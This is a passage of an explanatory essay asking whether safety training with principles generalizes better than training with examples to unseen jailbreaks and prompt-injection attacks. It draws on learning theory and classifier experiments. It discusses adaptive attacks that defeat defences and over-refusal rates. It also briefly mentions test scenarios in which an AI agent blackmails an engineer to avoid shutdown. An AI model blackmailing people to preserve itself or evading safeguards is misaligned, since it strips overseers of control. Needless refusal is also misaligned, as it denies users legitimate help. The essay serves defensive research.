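# Do trained principles generalize to unseen attacks better than trained examples?

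## What is being compared: principles, examples and unseen attacks

Safety training teaches a language model what to refuse and how to behave when a request is harmful or deceptive. Developers can show the model examples of attacks together with the right responses. They can also give it principles, which are general statements of what it should do, or why, that cover cases nobody listed. Either approach can do well on the kind of material used in training. It is harder to tell which works better on attacks and situations that training left out.

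In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict text using enormous quantities of writing, mostly from the internet, and it learns facts, languages and styles. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material. The model may imitate written responses (supervised fine-tuning), or produce its own and receive a numerical reward for the good ones (reinforcement learning). Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The simplest kind of safety fine-tuning is refusal training, which pairs harmful requests with short refusals. Adversarial example training pairs attacks with short refusals, and neither method gives reasons for refusing.

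A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training taught it to refuse, often by disguising or rewording the request. Developers cannot list jailbreaks in advance because there is no fixed set of ways to phrase or frame a request. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts. The report also describes how developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they fix the failures people have found while attackers look for new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges the same problem for misbehaviour in general, whether or not an attacker is involved.

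Missing an attack can have serious consequences. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the start of July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Leading models differ in how hard they are to break. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak for four of them, and the highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. These estimates don't show which kind of training produced the difference.

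### Why the same examples can teach different rules

Suppose a café owner trains an assistant to take orders and wants it to follow the principle of declining anything the guest cannot safely eat. The owner gives it four worked examples, shown in the top four rows of the table.

| Guest | Order | Right answer | Rule: "decline if the order names a nut" | Rule: "decline if the guest cannot safely eat it" |
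|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy | Walnut cake | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Nut allergy | Almond biscuit | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| No allergy | Lemon tart | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| No allergy | Apple pie | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| New case: no allergy | Walnut cake | Serve | Decline | Serve |
| New case: nut allergy | Marzipan slice | Decline | Serve | Decline |

The word "walnut" or "almond" is a surface cue, meaning that it predicts the right answer in training but isn't the reason for it. The cue and the principle agree on the owner's four cases, so scores on those cases, or on more like them, can't show which one the assistant learned. The two new cases can, because an assistant that follows the cue gets both wrong. It turns away a guest who could eat the cake, and it serves marzipan, an almond paste, to a guest who can't eat it. The rule "decline whenever the guest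 has an allergy" also fits all four training cases. It gets both new cases right too, and fails only when the allergic guest asks for lemon tart.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define a whole training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally low expected error on data like the training data. Ordinary testing measures only that error, so it cannot distinguish among these models, and which one training returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting state. D'Amour and colleagues varied only such details in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The resulting models performed equally well on ordinary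 tests but differed on tests designed to probe them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its measure on the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions out of distribution, meaning on data different in kind from the training set, and the café example has at least three such ways.

Refusal training can have the same problem. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and training pairs all of it with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful content from training requests and gave the harmless remainders to a model before and after training. The model refused under 4% of them before training and 71% afterwards, even though the training mix included ordinary requests with helpful answers. It also refused 45% of looser rewordings, which kept less of the original text. Since none of these requests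 were still harmful, the refusals were tracking resemblance to the training requests. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) treats the safety judgements of models that reason before answering as also prone to shortcuts based on wording and format.

The café owner can try to fix this by adding a case that distinguishes between the possible reasons for declining, such as walnut cake served to a guest with no allergy, or by stating the actual reason. Adding cases works only if somebody thinks of the misleading cue, while a stated reason has no effect unless the model connects it to its own conduct, which isn't guaranteed.

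### How a principle gets into training

Principles reach a model by four routes, which differ in how much of the principle the model itself ever reads.

A model trained from written principles may never read them. Developers write a specification, or spec, a document of the principles or rules they want the model to follow, and human raters or another model use it to select, write or score the training answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) puts two well-known methods in this class: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model judge answers against written principles. Only the resulting labels enter training, so the model has to work out the rule from the cases. This method therefore has the same underspecification problem as other training by example, however good the spec is.

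Rationale supervision trains a model on the reason for each answer as well as the answer itself. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* by giving a language model harmful requests together with written guidelines. They kept the responses that refused and whose reasoning followed the guidelines, then trained a model on the requests, reasoning and refusals without the guidelines. Most of the guidelines covered how to reason (take several steps, check your own work), with little on what to permit, so they are principles only in a limited sense.

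Developers can also teach principles through synthetic document training. They have a model write documents about the intended behaviour, in the style of pretraining text, and then train on them. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Anthropic's constitution, the company's name for its spec, and added fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. A model trained this way could learn to recite the constitution without changing its behaviour. The researchers checked for this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to behave better in a test scenario.

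In the remaining approach, the model recalls the principle and reasons about it each time it answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches this by training the model on responses whose chain of thought refers to the relevant parts of the spec.

All four routes use examples at some stage. Deliberative alignment fine-tunes on prompts paired with responses. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with chat transcripts, and concluded that principles and demonstrations together worked best. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for a user. He, Wang and colleagues trained the agent on varied machine-generated attacks, and rewarded it for reasoning about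 whether its next step served the user's task. Even bare refusal training reflects a principle, perhaps an unstated one, because someone decided which requests to refuse. Most working methods therefore fall somewhere between pure principles and pure examples.

This makes results hard to interpret. When training with reasons works better than training without them, the reasons may explain the improvement. But the text with reasons is usually longer, may be better written, and may simply have taught the model to think before answering. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra computation that reasoning brings. A clean comparison would vary only the principle and keep length, writing quality and the amount of reasoning the same.

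### How far from training a test lies

Passing a test on an unseen case is stronger or weaker evidence of generalization depending on how far the case is from the training data and in what way it differs. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network trained to recognise forks with three to five tines. Another fork of similar design is only slightly new to the network. A two-tined wooden fork, lit from behind and seen from below through a transparent table, is much further from the training data. A six-tined fork is familiar in every respect except the number of tines, but the network may well get it wrong.

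Attacks can be new to a safety-trained model to four different degrees, which should be treated separately. The mildest is a new request in a known attack style, such as another plain harmful question for a model already trained to refuse them. Wang and colleagues found that refusal training with only about 800 harmful requests worked well in this case, so a good score here is weak evidence that a model has learned any principle.

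A held-out attack family is a type of attack with no examples in training. The same refusal-trained models did poorly when harmful requests came in four such forms, including ciphers and past-tense rewording. In any such test, an attack absent from fine-tuning may still appear in the pretraining text, where people discuss published jailbreaks. Attack families also overlap, so how hard the test is depends on where the experimenter drew the line between them.

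An adaptive attacker watches how a particular defence responds and adjusts the attack to it. A study by He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences against prompt injection. On one small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), the success rate of the most effective attack, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% once the attacker could adapt. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the fixed attacks were run on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases drawn from a vulnerable subset. But the general finding doesn't depend on that experiment. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 defences with strong adaptive attacks and found none of them robust. An adaptive attacker doesn't need to invent a new family of attacks, because they can search for inputs on which a particular model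 fails. They can do the same to a model trained on principles, by searching for inputs on which it applies those principles badly.

Some unfamiliar situations involve no attacker. Kutasov and colleagues study fictional scenarios in which a model working as an autonomous agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models that misbehaved had received nearly all their safety training in ordinary chat, which did not cover such scenarios. These scenarios test a model's judgement in an unfamiliar setting, while jailbreaks test whether it can recognise a disguised forbidden request. A training method could plausibly improve one ability without improving the other, so evidence about one should count as only weak evidence about the other.

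### Attack success and over-refusal as a pair

The usual score for a defence is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. Used alone, this score can rank a useless model first. Suppose two models each receive the same 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests. Model A refuses all 200. Model B complies with six of the attacks and refuses two of the harmless requests. A has the lower attack success rate, 0% compared with 6% for B, but its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, is 100% compared with 2% for B.

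The two rates correspond to the two ways the café's cue went wrong. A cue can be too broad, which causes over-refusal, or too narrow, which lets attacks through. Making a model more likely to refuse any request stops more attacks but increases over-refusal. Lowering both rates at once takes a better rule, so a claim that a model has learned a principle needs both numbers.

Real training can produce models close to model A. In one of Xue and colleagues' experiments, refusal training cut attack success from 80% or more to 1.4% or less on three collections of harmful requests, but the trained model refused about 96% of grade-school maths problems. Its average attack success rate and average refusal rate on harmless requests added up to about 90 points, the same as before training. They then replaced the roughly 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples in the training mix with 248 made by removing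 the harm from harmful requests. Refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, while attack success rose to between 2% and 8%. This favours examples, since well-chosen ones did much to reduce the model's reliance on a cue without stating any reason. However, the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests in two of the harder collections.

A high refusal rate also does not ensure safety. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, a model refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones, while another had both rates under 1%. For agents, measures of over-refusal also have to include unfinished tasks. An agent that drops the user's task whenever it meets a suspicious file will have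 a low attack success rate, but He and colleagues count the dropped task as a failure of the defence.

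## Theory: what an explanation adds to an example

The café owner could explain one worked case to the assistant instead of showing it many. In the 1980s, researchers built programs that learned this way, using a method called explanation-based learning. Such a program takes a single example of a concept, uses background knowledge to prove that the example fits the concept, and keeps only the details the proof needed. Because every step can be inspected, the method shows what an explanation can add to an example and what the learner must already know. Statistical learning theory quantifies how many fewer examples are needed, and also shows why needing fewer examples is different from handling unfamiliar ones.

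### One cup and a proof

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described a general version of the method. In one of their illustrations, a program has to learn to recognise cups, a problem that Patrick Winston and colleagues had posed three years earlier. The program starts with a functional definition of a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel. This definition is correct, but a vision system cannot detect liftability, so the learned rule has to mention only structural features that the system can detect, such as handles and flat bottoms.

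The program also has a domain theory, a set of general rules and facts about the subject. Here it contains three rules: a light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with a hollow that points upward is an open vessel. Finally, the program receives one training example, a particular cup described by a list of facts. Mitchell and colleagues include the name of its owner, Edgar. In the retelling by DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, the cup is red.

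The program first proves that this object is a cup by chaining the three rules from the listed facts to the definition. The table shows what each fact contributes.

| Fact about the object | Its part in the proof | In the learned rule? |
|---|---|---|
| It is light | With the handle, makes it liftable | Yes |
| It has a handle | With the lightness, makes it liftable | Yes |
| It has a flat bottom | Makes it stable | Yes |
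| It has an upward-pointing hollow | Makes it an open vessel | Yes |
| It is red | None | No |
| It belongs to Edgar | None | No |

Colour and ownership have no part in the proof, so the program drops them. It then works backwards through the proof to find general conditions under which it still holds. For the cup, this only means replacing the particular object with any object. The resulting rule is that anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup.

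Mitchell and colleagues describe a program that learns when one object can safely go on top of another from a single example, a box on an end table. Its theory contains the rules that a lighter object is safe to stack on a heavier one, that weight is volume times density, and that end tables weigh 5 units by default. By working back through its proof that the box is safe there, the program derives a general rule that an object is safe to put on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. Nobody had listed that product as a feature to consider, and a program that only compared examples would have had to try a vast number of simpler features first.

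Programs of that second sort look for what the examples have in common, so they can't determine from one red cup whether cups have to be red. They need cups in other colours. This is the same underspecification problem as in the café case, and a proof solves it without further examples, as long as the domain theory is right.

But one proof doesn't cover every cup. A conical styrofoam cup has no handle, so it doesn't fit the rule learned from Edgar's cup. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kedar-Cabelli for merging the explanations of several examples, which would give a rule that covers cups with either a handle or a conical shape. Examples are therefore still useful when the general definition is known, because they show different ways to satisfy it.

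### What the method can't supply

The rule about cups was already implicit in the definition and domain theory the program started with, so with enough time it could have derived the rule without Edgar's cup. The example only led it to a rule for a kind of cup that exists, rather than for one of the many possible designs that nobody makes.

In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) used this observation to classify learning programs. He counts a system as knowing everything that follows logically from the facts it holds. By that standard, a program that learns which steps to try first when solving integrals gets faster but knows nothing new, since an exhaustive search would always have found the same solutions. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning. In knowledge-level learning, the system's knowledge grows, which in a purely deductive system can happen only when facts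 come from outside. In one of his examples, a database holds the rule that all men are mortal but can't determine whether Homer is mortal until someone enters the fact that Homer is a man.

Programs that generalise from examples reach new conclusions without an argument to support them. Dietterich describes a program that receives a small red square and a big black circle, both labelled pretty, and a small black circle labelled not pretty. It infers that all big or red things are pretty. The three examples don't imply this rule. The program selects it for its form, favouring general rules with few alternatives.

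Mitchell and colleagues accept that their method only works out what the learner implicitly knows, but they think this description makes it sound more trivial than it is. The rules of chess determine the best strategy, but working out good strategy from them is still hard. Dietterich notes that someone who has just heard the rules plays miserably. A developer who states a principle to a model could therefore be giving it a new fact, like the one about Homer, or helping it use what it already knew, as study does for a chess player.

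Even correct rules can slow a program down, because it has to check whether each one applies. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) required that the benefits of using a rule outweigh the time spent on these checks. Suppose a rule takes one millisecond to check and saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, which is in one problem out of a hundred. Over a hundred problems, the program spends 100 milliseconds checking the rule and saves 50. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) warned that rules learned from explanations may in practice be useless for this reason. Minton's system, PRODIGY/EBL, therefore compared the time its learned rules saved with the time spent checking them. A later analysis, *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, found that explanation-based learning fails to speed up problem solving in some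 domains, and traced the system's successes to explanations that don't repeat their own argument. This utility problem affects speed, so it matters less for resisting attacks than the possibility that the theory is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues expected theories to be imperfect in most real tasks. Economic theory can't prove why a particular share doubled in a year, but it can suggest that the company's cash is relevant and the president's middle initial isn't. Quantum physics could in principle explain why a box is safe to stack, but the derivation would be impossibly long. A theory can also contradict itself, as when the default weight of an end table is 5 but the volume and density of a particular table may give a different figure.

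DeJong and Mooney illustrate how an approximate theory goes wrong with a cup that has a suitcase handle and looks much like a small pail. It meets every condition of the learned rule, but nobody can drink from it while holding the handle, because the hand is in the way. Adding "can be drunk from" to the definition doesn't remove the problem, which comes from an interaction between the handle and drinking. A program that checked for every such interaction would be extremely slow. They suggest keeping the simple theory and learning from its failures. When a supposed cup turns out to be unusable, the program can trace back through its proof to find the steps responsible. They knew of no system that did this at the time.

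A request can satisfy the wording of a safety principle and still defeat its purpose. The suggested repair can only be made after a failure, as in adversarial example training, but an explanation of the failure might lead to a broader fix than the failed case alone would.

### Letting data correct the theory

If nobody can write down a complete theory, a program might learn one from data and estimate how far to trust it. Mitchell and Thrun, in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, tried this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. The domain theory consisted of five small neural networks, one for each of the robot's actions, trained on data to predict the state that would follow that action.

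After each run, the method uses these networks to predict each step of the run in turn. It then calculates how the final reward would have changed if some feature of an earlier state, such as the distance to the obstacle, had been slightly different. These rates of change are called slopes. The robot is learning a function that estimates the future reward of each action in each state, and the method fits this function to the slopes as well as to the rewards the robot received. A slope near zero means the feature makes almost no difference at that point, much as colour made no difference to the proof about the cup.

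The networks can be wrong, so Mitchell and Thrun gave the slopes less weight when the networks had predicted the run badly. If the predictions for two successive steps were each 90% accurate, a slope carried back over both steps received 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the weight of an observed reward. They compared nine domain theories, training the networks on 5 to 8,192 examples each. The robot performed better with better theories, and with the poorest ones it did about as well as when it learned from rewards alone. These results are averages of only three runs, and Mitchell and Thrun expected the advantage to vanish once there was enough data. In *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1993) also found that the method needed significantly fewer examples than ordinary learning and tolerated errors in the theory.

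This safeguard works because a robot can compare each prediction with what happened next. A language model that mistakes a disguised attack for a harmless request usually gets no correction, so it could keep relying on a bad theory.

### How many examples an explanation saves

An explanation narrows the set of rules a learner might adopt, and a standard result in learning theory shows how many fewer examples the learner then needs. Let H be the set of rules, or hypotheses, that the learner could adopt, and let |H| be the number of them. Assume that H is finite and contains one hypothesis that is always right, and that the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all m training examples. Assume also that the training examples and the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

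A bad hypothesis, with an error rate above ε, fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, the chance that even one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Setting ε = δ = 0.05 means the learner should have at most 5% error with at least 95% confidence. With 2^20 hypotheses (about a million), ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so about 337 examples are enough. If an explanation rules out all but 2^8 (256) of the hypotheses, ln|H| falls to 5.55 and about 171 examples are enough.

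That is a small saving for an explanation that left only one in every 4,096 hypotheses. The sample size depends on the logarithm of |H|, so each halving of the set saves only about 14 examples. The saving also requires the right hypothesis to be among the 256 that remain.

Neural networks have too many possible settings to count this way. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to them by treating an explanation as a constraint on how a model responds to its inputs. For example, changing a spurious feature, such as the background of an image, should have little effect on the output. Annotators supply constraints for a sample of inputs, and the learner looks for a model that fits the labelled examples while keeping its average violation of the constraints below a tolerance, τ.

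The theorem in that work bounds the resulting model's error by the sum of three terms. The first is the error of the best model that meets a slightly stricter form of the constraint. The second is twice the Rademacher complexity of the models that roughly meet the constraint. This complexity measures how well such models could fit random labels, and hence how easily one could fit the training data by luck. The third depends only on the number of labelled examples and the confidence required. Tightening the constraint lowers the second term but can raise the first, and too small a τ may exclude every good model. The gain can still be large. For linear models whose inputs have many features and are spread evenly over a sphere, confining the weights to within a small angle τ of a given direction multiplies the complexity by roughly τ.

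In experiments, Pukdee and colleagues found that explanations helped mainly when labels were scarce. Even crude explanations were useful. On text from YouTube and Yelp, the explanations were simple word tests, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a favourable review, and their method beat the alternatives in most settings. They also tried the more obvious approach of adding a training penalty whenever the model violated an explanation. In a synthetic task with small neural networks, models trained this way followed the explanation less closely on new inputs than models trained by the researchers' method, which also used unlabelled data. A model can therefore follow a principle on the cases its trainers checked and violate it on others, even when all the cases come from the same source.

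### When the test cases come from somewhere else

These guarantees all apply only to the training distribution. Pukdee and colleagues draw the labelled examples and the explained examples from one distribution and measure error on that same distribution. At the café, a guarantee of at most 5% error on orders like the first four would hold for both the nut-word rule and the true rule, but it would not cover an order for walnut cake from a guest without an allergy.

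Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed what happens when training cases come from a source distribution S and test cases from a different target distribution T. For every hypothesis h in H, their bound in its simplest form is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error of h on the target. The first term on the right is its error on the source, which the training error estimates. The second term, ½ d(S, T), measures the distance between the two distributions. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of hypotheses in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source cases and how often it disagrees on target cases. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single hypothesis in H achieves, so no choice within H avoids it.

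Suppose the café opens a second branch. The nut-word rule and the true rule agree on every order at the first branch but disagree on 40% of orders at the second. With both rules in H, the distance term is at least 0.40, so the bound can't guarantee an error rate below 40% for any rule. If a correct principle excluded the nut-word rule, and each remaining pair of rules disagreed about equally often at both branches, the distance term would become small. λ would be zero because the true rule would still be in H.

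Now suppose the owner states the wrong principle, that the assistant should decline any order that names a nut, and this leaves only the nut-word rule in H. The source error is zero because the rule fits the first branch perfectly. The distance is also zero because H has no other rule that could disagree with this one. But λ is 0.40, and the assistant gets 40% of the orders at the new branch wrong. In general, ruling out hypotheses either lowers the distance term or leaves it unchanged, and either raises λ or leaves it unchanged. The owner can't detect an increase in λ from source data alone, because calculating λ requires correct answers from the target.

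A principle might also shrink the distance between the two distributions by changing how the model represents a case. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had earlier argued, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, that choosing good features is crucial for moving between domains. Two requests with completely different wording can look alike when described by the harm they would cause. But if the description omits something that matters, such as whether the person has permission, the two distributions may look more similar while λ rises.

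The bound is only an upper limit on the target error, so a model may do well on a target that is far from its training data. The bound is more useful for seeing how a principle could help or hurt than for predicting a real language model's failure rate, because the distance term and λ would be very hard to measure. Adaptive attackers add a further difficulty by shifting the target distribution towards the cases the model gets wrong.

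### Safe behaviour may be harder to copy

The Ben-David bound applies to any behaviour, not just safety. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that the ability to do a task safely is inherently harder to transfer to new tasks than the ability to do it at all. In their set-up, a learner copies a teacher on one set of tasks and then attempts others. The teacher either works safely or ignores safety.

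The proof by Slutzky and colleagues concerns linear control, in which a controller steers a system whose next state is a weighted sum of its present state, the controller's action and an outside disturbance. Each task specifies how heavily to penalise different deviations from the desired state. For every task, one controller performs best when safety is ignored, and another, the safe controller, performs best against the worst disturbances within a set limit. The researchers compared how sharply the two controllers change from task to task, using the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. When the constant is high, the relationship between task and controller is generally harder to learn from a few tasks, because similar tasks can need quite different controllers.

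They proved that, under certain technical conditions, the constant for safe control is at least c times the constant for unsafe control. The factor c can be arbitrarily large but can also fall below one. In a one-dimensional system where the action's effect and cost are both set to 1, their formula reduces to c = 1/(6a), where a is the fraction of the state that carries over to the next step. If a is 0.05, the constant for safe control is at least 3.3 times the constant for unsafe control. If a is 0.2, c is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't establish which constant is larger. In simulations of four-dimensional systems, the estimated constant was consistently larger for safe control, including in cases that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

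Slutzky and colleagues then measured how much the learner's actions differed from the teacher's in linear control and in two less idealised settings. The scale of this error varies between settings, so the useful comparisons are between teachers within one setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, finite training data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
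| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe: avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Safe: copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the last setting, a Llama model with about one billion parameters learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to handle customer records in a simulated web browser. The safe teacher had safety requirements in its prompt, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The learner's error was 57% higher on unseen tasks than on training tasks with the safe teacher, and 7% higher with the unsafe one. These errors measure departures from the teacher's actions, not the harm they would cause.

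The experiment did not test principles, because the learner received the task, the browser pages and its own past actions, but not the written requirements in its teacher's prompt. It had to infer those requirements from the demonstrations, much like a model trained on answers that follow a spec it never reads. The results give reason to expect trouble when safety training relies on demonstrations alone, at least for small models, but they don't show whether reading the requirements would have helped. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. A principle might provide one, since a short rule about notifying the user before saving personal information could apply to many tasks, but they did not try this.

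### What could serve as the domain theory in a language model

Language models aren't given an explicit domain theory, so saying what serves as one is a matter of interpretation. The most likely candidate is the general knowledge a model picks up in pretraining, which includes what poisons do, how fraud works and how people disguise their intentions. A principle such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" would then be like the functional definition of a cup, correct but hard to apply directly to a piece of text. Pretraining knowledge would connect the details of a request to harm, as the domain theory connects a handle to lifting, and the chain of thought would serve as the proof. Some experiments on open-weight models suggest that models contain safety knowledge that refusal training leaves unused. If so, stating a principle could change their behaviour without adding to their knowledge,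 which would be symbol-level learning in Dietterich's terms.

Winston's original program may be a closer match to a language model than the tidier version with three general rules. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, the original had no general rules and worked from a library of annotated cases. It inferred that a flat bottom makes a cup stable because a flat bottom makes a brick stable, and that a handle makes a cup liftable because a handle makes a suitcase liftable. It generalised from these explanations even though they were plausible arguments, not proofs. A language model's knowledge also comes from many particular texts, some of which contradict one another. Reasoning of this kind can be useful, but it also accepts the pail-cup as a cup, because a handle like that would work on a suitcase.

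The comparison is weakest at the step where the program discards colour. An explanation-based program builds its rule from the proof, so a feature with no part in the proof can't affect the rule. Fine-tuning has no such step. It makes the training text, including any rationale, more probable, and a surface cue that helps to predict the text can still influence the result. A model could learn to write that a request is harmful, and then refuse, whenever a familiar cue appears. The cue would then determine the answer even though the stated reason was a good one.

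If this interpretation is right, principles should help most with new attacks whose harm the model can recognise from its general knowledge. They should help less when recognising the harm takes specialist knowledge the model lacks, or when the attack hides the harm too well for the model to detect it. More capable models should also gain more from the same principle, because they have more knowledge to connect it to.

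## Experiments with human rationales in text and image classifiers

Fine-tuning has no step that discards features unrelated to the stated reason, and researchers have tried several ways of adding one. Most of their experiments use classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a few categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Each training example comes with a rationale, given either as marked words or pixels or as a written sentence.

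Researchers have tried machine versions of three methods the café owner could use. The owner could mark "nut allergy" and "walnut" on an order slip and penalise the assistant for relying on anything else. The owner could also split the job, so that one person copies out the words that matter and another decides from those words alone. Or the owner could require the assistant to write a reason with every answer, such as "the guest is allergic to nuts and this cake contains walnuts".

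### Marking the words and pixels that matter

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, between eight and nine per review on average. For each phrase, they made a contrast example by deleting only that phrase from the review.

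The classifier gave every word a weight and combined the weights into a score, which was positive for favourable reviews. For each favourable review, training added the requirement

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where w is the list of weights, x represents the words of the original review, v represents the words of the contrast example, and μ is a margin. If μ is 0.3 and a review scores 1.4, the same review should score no more than 1.1 without the phrase "the romance was enchanting". The classifier could break this requirement at a cost, which allowed for highlighted phrases that matter little.

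With the largest training set, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. But the 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the result doesn't show whether rationales help out of distribution. The study also shows that highlighted phrases capture reasons only loosely. One paid annotator marked 70% of the second's phrases, while the second marked only 42% of the first's. When two annotators classified a review differently, they sometimes marked the same phrase as support for opposite verdicts.

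Neural networks don't have one weight per word, so they need another measure of reliance. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, the rate at which a network's output changes when one feature of the input changes slightly. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, has three terms:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

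The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which trains the network to give right answers. Here n indexes the training examples and k the categories. The label y_nk is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to category k. An example adds 0.11 to the loss when the network gives the right category a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 when it gives 0.5.

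The second term is for right reasons. The index d runs over features such as pixels. The annotator sets A_nd to 1 if feature d should be irrelevant in example n, and to 0 otherwise. The expression after A_nd is the input gradient of the sum of the log probabilities. The term squares this gradient, so relying on a marked feature raises the loss whichever way the feature pushes the answer. Unmarked features add nothing because their A_nd is 0.

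The last term penalizes large network parameters, θ_i, a standard precaution against fitting noise. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. The researchers usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size. At that value, a gradient of 0.02 at one marked pixel adds 0.4 to the loss. If λ₁ is much larger, the second term far outweighs the first, and the network does no better than guessing.

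Mitchell and Thrun's robot also learned from gradients, but it got them from a learned theory. Ross and colleagues instead have a person specify only which gradients should be zero. They don't require large gradients on relevant features, because a network that is already sure of its answer can properly have small gradients everywhere.

Their main test added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. When the annotations marked the square as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

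In a simpler test, a network sorted small coloured images into two classes. Either a rule about the corner pixels or a rule about the top row could separate the classes perfectly. The network always learned the corner rule until the researchers penalised it for relying on the corners, after which it learned the top-row rule. Annotating 50 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough to cause this switch if every training batch included some of them. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant also reduced the number of images needed to reach 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100.

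In the digit experiment, however, the researchers knew where the misleading cue was because they had put it there. A developer facing unknown attacks doesn't have that information. Ross and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no annotations. They train a network, penalise the features it relied on most, train another, and repeat until an expert has several networks to choose from, though the expert still has to recognise which one uses the right reasons. On the digits, one repetition recovered the lost accuracy.

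### When a model looks in the right place

An annotator doesn't need to know the cue to outline the relevant part of an image and treat everything outside it as irrelevant, as doctors can do with X-rays. The hope is that a network that relies on the same parts of an X-ray as a doctor will also work at a new hospital. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started with this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* and found evidence against it.

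They first made images containing either one or two crosses and trained networks to distinguish the two kinds. A marker in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct answer in training, but its position had the opposite meaning in testing. The ordinary network learned the marker and ranked the test images almost perfectly backwards. Penalising gradients outside the outlined crosses stopped this, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. A simpler method worked better. It shuffled the pixels outside the outline and penalised any difference between the network's internal responses to the original and shuffled images.

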